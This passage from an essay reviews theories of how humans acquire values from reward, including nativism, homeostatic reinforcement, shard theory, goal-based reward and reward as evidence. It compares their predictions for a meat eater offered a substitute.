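In the view De Font-Reaulx calls nativism, r is an innate signal set off by a short list of things, such as rich food, sex and injury. Everything else gets its value by predicting those things, as the sound did for the mouse. People value a $20 note because of what it usually leads to. Only the innate rewards are terminal values, and a substitute should work if it sets off the same signals. If something no longer leads to an innate reward, people should gradually stop wanting it.

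A simple version of nativism has trouble with appetite, because the same drink can be delightful or sickening depending on how thirsty a person is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, therefore define reward by the body's needs. The body has a setpoint, or ideal level, for things such as water and salt, and a drink is rewarding if it brings the body closer to it. In symbols,

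reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

where H is the current level, K is what the drink adds, and D is a measure of how far the body is from its setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 10, D is the square of the gap, and a drink adds 3. At a level of 4, the gap shrinks from 6 to 3, so the reward is 36 − 9 = 27. At 8, the drink overshoots slightly and the reward is 4 − 1 = 3. At 10 it is 0 − 9 = −9, and the drink is unpleasant. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, under this definition, seeking rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

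But an animal tastes a drink long before the drink reaches its blood. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) proposes that animals use taste to predict a drink's effects on them, and correct the prediction after feeling those effects. This would explain why rats that are short of sodium drink lithium salt as readily as sodium salt, though lithium doesn't restore their sodium level. The two salts activate the same taste fibres. Potassium salt doesn't activate those fibres, and it has little appeal to the rats. Duriez and colleagues built simulated rats that behave the same way. This is a modest success, because they had adjusted the model to reproduce the dislike of potassium and had assumed that lithium and sodium taste alike to a rat that has tried neither.

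On this account, a substitute that tastes right but fails to meet the need should be popular at first and then lose its appeal. Juechems and Summerfield mention two findings that are hard to reconcile with this account. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no energy. If the sweet taste is a false prediction of energy, as a defender could argue, animals should learn to ignore it. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

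The model also explains only part of the salt experiments in the last section. In the model, salt becomes rewarding as soon as a salt-depleted rat tastes it, but the stored values of the rat's actions don't change until then. This fits the finding that dopamine cells responded to salt but not to its signal, but it doesn't explain why rats approached the signal before they had tasted salt while depleted.

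Both versions of nativism face the objection that they make love and science mere means to other rewards. If a mathematician values a proof only because proofs have led to praise, and praise to food and safety, then she is wrong to think she values it for its own sake. The easiest reply is to add to the list of innate rewards. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, includes friendship, esteem, protection, and seeing other people in pain or free from it. That helps explain love, because a mother can then find her child's happiness rewarding in itself. It doesn't help much with mathematics unless curiosity is added too, and a long enough list would make the theory compatible with any desire.

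### How conquest could become an end in itself

Rigoli's second reply is that the brain turns means into ends. He divides values into three levels. Basic values are innate, like the nativist's rewards. Contextual values are things that lead to basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values are general aims, such as "conquer land" or "be honest", which a person follows in every setting because they tend to lead to basic values in most settings.

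His example is Alexander the Great, who has to decide between a life of conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each aim tells him what to do in each place. At the palace, for instance, a conqueror rallies the nobles and a lover of luxury drinks. Rigoli assigns each of these actions a probability of bringing basic rewards, such as admiration:

| Aim | On the battlefield | At the palace | In the marketplace | Average |
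|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

In Rigoli's model, the brain assumes that life has turned out to be rewarding and infers which aim most likely made it so. If Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place and starts with no favourite aim, Bayes' rule gives conquest a probability of 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.5, and the others about 0.25 each. He chooses conquest and then pursues it for its own sake, even at the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that people evolved to do this because following one aim everywhere is much easier than working out what is best each time. But if seeing the palace makes him stop thinking about the other places, luxury beats conquest by 0.6 to 0.4, and he chooses the wine.

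The model separates how hard someone pursues an aim from how happy it makes them. A man who believes he must suffer for his sins may seek suffering with great energy because the alternatives look even worse to him, but he will be miserable. The model also predicts that people who grow up in similar conditions will arrive at similar ultimate values, since they start with the same basic ones.

Conquest is an end for Alexander if he would keep pursuing it even after it stopped bringing rewards. Rigoli leaves open whether he would, saying that people may keep learning throughout their lives but also that childhood and adolescence may be critical periods. If Alexander keeps checking whether conquest brings rewards, it is still a means, though one he reviews less often than others. If he stopped checking at sixteen, he now wants conquest for itself. This would be one way for a motive to become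 independent of its origins, as Allport thought the sailor's love of the sea had.

### Many small wants

Another difficulty for nativism is wireheading. If people want the reward signal itself, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. But compulsive scrolling on a phone comes fairly close to that, and we regard it as a problem and can decide to stop.

The reward signal changes which things the mouse approaches, but the learning rule doesn't require the mouse to want reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values on this idea in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the AI research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. After many such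 events, the person has a "friendship shard", a tendency to favour certain plans in the situations where it formed. The person wants to be with the friend, not to have the rewarding feeling that led them to want this.

On this view, only some crude reward circuits are innate. A baby who likes sweet juice first learns to grab a juice pouch in front of them, then to crawl towards one, and later to think about where one might be. Adults have many such wants, each tied to particular situations, and what they do depends on which are active and how strong they are. These wants need not be means to one another, so a person can have many terminal values at once. When circumstances change, different wants may become active, so someone who smokes only at parties may not miss cigarettes on holiday. People should find it easy to accept a substitute in places where they never learned to want the original.

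Critics object that shard theory neglects reasoning. Someone on a diet can want a chocolate bar and still leave it because of something she read that morning. People also learn many of their values from parents and books, without first receiving a reward for each one. A shard theorist can reply that a desire to be healthy may itself be a shard, which steers her away from the sweet shop before her desire for chocolate is active. This seems possible, but it doesn't yet explain how one sentence in a newspaper can change what someone wants before she has acted on it.

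Another complaint is that shard theory is hard to test. Nobody has said how many shards a person has or how to recognise one in the brain, so a researcher can invent a new shard for any behaviour. The best reply is that the theory predicts people will want something most where it has rewarded them before. If two people like the same food equally, but one has eaten it only at home and the other only at football matches, each should want it most where they have eaten it. But psychologists expect much the same from ordinary conditioning, so this result would support shard theory without favouring it over older theories. Artificial networks may offer a better test, because researchers can look inside them. Some researchers have begun to search for separate goals in a network that learned to find cheese in mazes.

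### Reaching a goal

Juechems and Summerfield keep the idea of a setpoint but apply it to goals that people acquire. They suggest that someone can be a certain distance from financial security, good health or being a decent person, just as a thirsty animal is some distance from having enough water. Reward is then the progress made:

R = old distance from the goals − new distance from the goals

The setpoints for food and water are innate, and most others are learned. The goals themselves are terminal. A schoolgirl can decide to become a lawyer without comparing every possible future, and passing an exam is then rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal.

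This account predicts that most goods are imperfect substitutes. Suppose a man is 3 units short of the money he wants and 3 units short of the company he wants. If distances combine as they do on a map, he is √(9 + 9) = 4.24 from his goals. Two units of money would leave him √(1 + 9) = 3.16 away, a reward of 1.08. One unit of each would leave him √(4 + 4) = 2.83 away, a reward of 1.41. He should prefer the mixture, and as he gets richer, each extra unit of money should matter less to him.

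Juechems and colleagues tested this by having people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The zoo earned only as much as the smaller of the two numbers, so two lions and six elephants earned 2. People considered both which animal they were short of and how many of each they could get, and activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how much each choice restored the balance. But the rules rewarded balance, so the experiment doesn't show that people seek it among their own goals. As evidence from outside the laboratory, Juechems and Summerfield cite research on taxi drivers who went home once they had earned a certain amount, even when customers were plentiful, though other economists have disputed this finding.

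The goal-based view has most difficulty explaining how anyone acquires the first learned goal. A learner would normally adopt a goal because it promised reward. But if reward is progress towards a goal, the learner must already have one. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this circularity and say that they don't know how people arrive at their goals. One of their suggestions is that hunger and other innate needs lead to simple goals, and those to more complex ones. This removes the circularity, but it also makes the law degree an indirect way to meet innate needs, which is the nativist picture that the theory was supposed to improve on. They also mention friends and advertising, which may well explain why the girl thought of law, but less easily why she took it up and ignored many other suggestions.

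*Liking versus Wanting* argues instead that people often form new goals without expecting anything good from the result. If that is right, the first learned goal doesn't need an earlier goal to justify it. But reward then no longer explains why people adopt the goals they do. A full theory would still have to explain why many people take up medicine or the piano and hardly anyone sets out to collect used envelopes.

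De Font-Reaulx also doubts that calories and a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, can play the same role in learning. A defender can reply that both close a gap, since proving a useful lemma brings the mathematician closer to her goal. But while the body can measure how short of water it is, a mathematician may wrongly believe for ten years that she is close to a proof, so her feeling of progress is at best a clue to how far she has come.

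### Reward as a clue

In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose that all rewards are evidence about what a person values. They start from the way people talk about themselves. Someone may say she was sure she would love sailing until she spent a weekend on a boat and didn't enjoy it, as if she had held a belief about her values and found out that it was false. De Font-Reaulx compares learning from reward to sight. The brain uses the image on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the image.

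Wentworth and Lorell describe someone eating *escamoles*, a Mexican dish, for the first time. They taste good, so the diner concludes that he values them. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When he hears that they are very healthy, he raises the estimate again, although this time he has felt no reward. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect, so his disgust says little about his values, and he partly disregards it.

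The last step follows from ordinary probability. Suppose the diner starts with even odds that *escamoles* suit his values. If he thinks he would feel disgust 20 per cent of the time at food that suits him and 80 per cent of the time at food that doesn't, disgust should lower the probability to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 20 per cent. But if he knows that insects disgust him 90 per cent of the time when they suit him and 95 per cent of the time when they don't, disgust should lower the probability only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent.

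In this account, the reward signals and the tendency to treat them as evidence are innate, and people learn everything they believe about their values. In de Font-Reaulx's version, no particular thing has terminal or instrumental value, because every motive is an estimate of one quantity, which he calls basic value. New circumstances supply evidence that changes these estimates, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. A person should accept a substitute if the evidence suggests that it is as good as the original, and that evidence can be something she reads. Wireheading loses its appeal, because someone who stimulates her own reward signal is only deceiving herself about what is valuable.

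The account must then explain what reward is evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, where more of it makes a person more motivated, and says it doesn't have to exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. We could explain everything Kurt does even if holiness didn't exist. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character. Readers can learn about Harry Potter and be wrong about him because many pages of text describe him consistently. In the same sense, a person's values are real if the simplest summary of all her reward signals is that one consistent set of values produced them. A drug rush that doesn't fit the pattern can be treated as a fault in the signal, just as viewers blame the television for a blue patch on the screen.

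A commenter on the follow-up raises the case of the salt-starved rat. One could say that it used to dislike salt and now values it, or that it has valued a balanced body all along. The reply is that the simpler summary of its rewards is the right one. That rule is workable for rats, but less clear for a child who grows up among people who admire hard work and comes to feel good about being dutiful. With different parents, she might have felt the same way about solving puzzles. Another commenter asks how to tell whether such a person has discovered her values or acquired them. Simplicity doesn't seem to settle this, because either history could produce perfectly consistent rewards.

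Reward signals can also mislead. De Font-Reaulx shows that, under some technical assumptions, temporal-difference learning will arrive at the true basic values if the signals are right on average. Suppose a doughnut is worth 2 to someone, and her signals are 0 and 4 equally often. The errors cancel out and her estimate settles around 2. But if sugar makes every doughnut feel like an 8, her estimate goes to 8 and stays there, however many she eats. De Font-Reaulx gives this as an example of learning failing, with healthy eating as the true value and sugar as the false signal.

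De Font-Reaulx answers that people can also reason about their values, as the woman does when she reads about the 600 calories. This works if she has good independent evidence that health matters more to her than sweetness. But on this theory her belief that she values health also rests on reward signals, perhaps the relief of getting over an illness, and she needs some reason to trust those more than the taste of sugar. On Wentworth and Lorell's test, if sweet things have felt good all her life, the simplest summary of her rewards may be that she values sweetness. De Font-Reaulx can say that sugar has misled her only because he stipulated from the start that she really values healthy eating.

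Drugs raise the same difficulty. Some users say the drug hijacks their brain, and others say they love it. A commenter on the follow-up suspects that people call a reward false when they dislike the idea of being someone who pursues it. If so, their verdict comes from a desire they already had rather than from a neutral look at the evidence.

### Which options come to mind

All these accounts look for values in what a person finds rewarding. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that values also lie in how people divide up their options before choosing. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and kept the rule against mixing meat and dairy. She is now an atheist and says the rule means nothing to her. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and this can lead to a different meal than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz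 concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because part of her old way of life survives in the questions she asks.

Another example is Hamza, who loves birds and always picks whichever option is best for them. He needs new windows and sees the choice as between single and double glazing. He buys double glazing because it is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating would have protected birds much better, but it doesn't occur to him to sort the windows by coating. If this happens often, Aronowitz would say that he doesn't care about birds wholeheartedly.

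Aronowitz rejects the objection that the way people divide their options only reflects what they find rewarding, arguing that people get their distinctions from many other places. The objection would hold for a well-designed robot, because its engineer would start with the reward and work out which distinctions the robot needs. A robot built to walk through hedge mazes would need a simple floor plan, while one built to trim the hedges would need to know their height. But in one study, French speakers watching a video tended to mark the start of a new event when someone changed direction, and German speakers didn't, probably because French uses a new verb at that point. People also remember old distinctions for a long time, and revising them all whenever their values changed would take a lot of effort.

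This is good evidence that people's options don't come only from their current values. It is weaker evidence that the options are themselves values, and Aronowitz says she knows of no study on whether past values survive in this way. Masha may just have a habit of thought. If she would happily eat a cheeseburger that a friend put in front of her, it seems more natural to say she no longer cares about the rule. Either way, Aronowitz has identified a way to change what people choose without changing what they find rewarding. People who construct their preferences when asked should be especially susceptible to this.

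### A meat eater and his substitute

One case shows where these accounts differ. Walter is sixty and has eaten meat nearly every day of his life. A company offers him a substitute that costs the same and is just as nourishing. In a blind test he enjoys both and can't tell them apart, but in the shop he can read the label.

Almost every account can explain it if Walter switches immediately and permanently. The details would be more informative. For example, under temporal-difference learning, a meat dinner might have a stored value of 10 and the substitute's unfamiliar label a value of 0. If the substitute were actually worth 10 as well, but Walter always chose the option with the higher stored value, he would never discover his error. If he were given free samples and corrected half of his error each time, his value for the substitute would rise to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 over three meals. A nativist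 would therefore expect samples to work better than leaflets, while someone who thinks of reward as evidence would expect a convincing leaflet to have some effect before Walter tasted the substitute.

A researcher could also make a version that tastes the same but has almost no protein, to see whether he tires of it. She could offer him the ordinary version both at a family barbecue and in a café he has never visited. Or she could keep the food the same and change the question from "beef or chicken?" to "spicy or mild?"

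If Walter turned down the substitute everywhere, even after many samples, an economist might say he wants tradition as well as flavour, and a goal theorist might say he wants to be the kind of man who serves a roast on Sundays. The table is based on the assumption that nobody adds such a value to an account after seeing what he does.

| Account | What Walter should do | What would change his choice |
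|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | Treat the two as equal once he knows about the substitute and can cook it, though more slowly than a younger man | A difference in price, cooking time or skill |
| Nativism | Ignore it at first, then come to like it as much as meat after enough tastings | Free samples |
| Homeostatic reward | Accept it for good, because it nourishes him as well as meat does | Removing the protein, which should make him lose interest after some meals |
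| Rigoli's ultimate values | Accept it, unless eating meat or keeping to tradition is an aim he follows everywhere | Doubt about that aim, more likely if he was never sure of it |
| Shard theory | Accept it in new places and want real meat where he has most enjoyed it | A change of setting |
| Goal-based view | Accept it if it meets his goals for dinner as well as meat does | A new goal, such as eating fewer animals |
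| Reward as evidence | Revise his opinion after tasting it, and discount any disgust that he puts down to the label | Good information, even before he tastes it |
| Aronowitz's possibilities | Overlook it while he asks himself which meat to have | A question or menu that puts it among his options |
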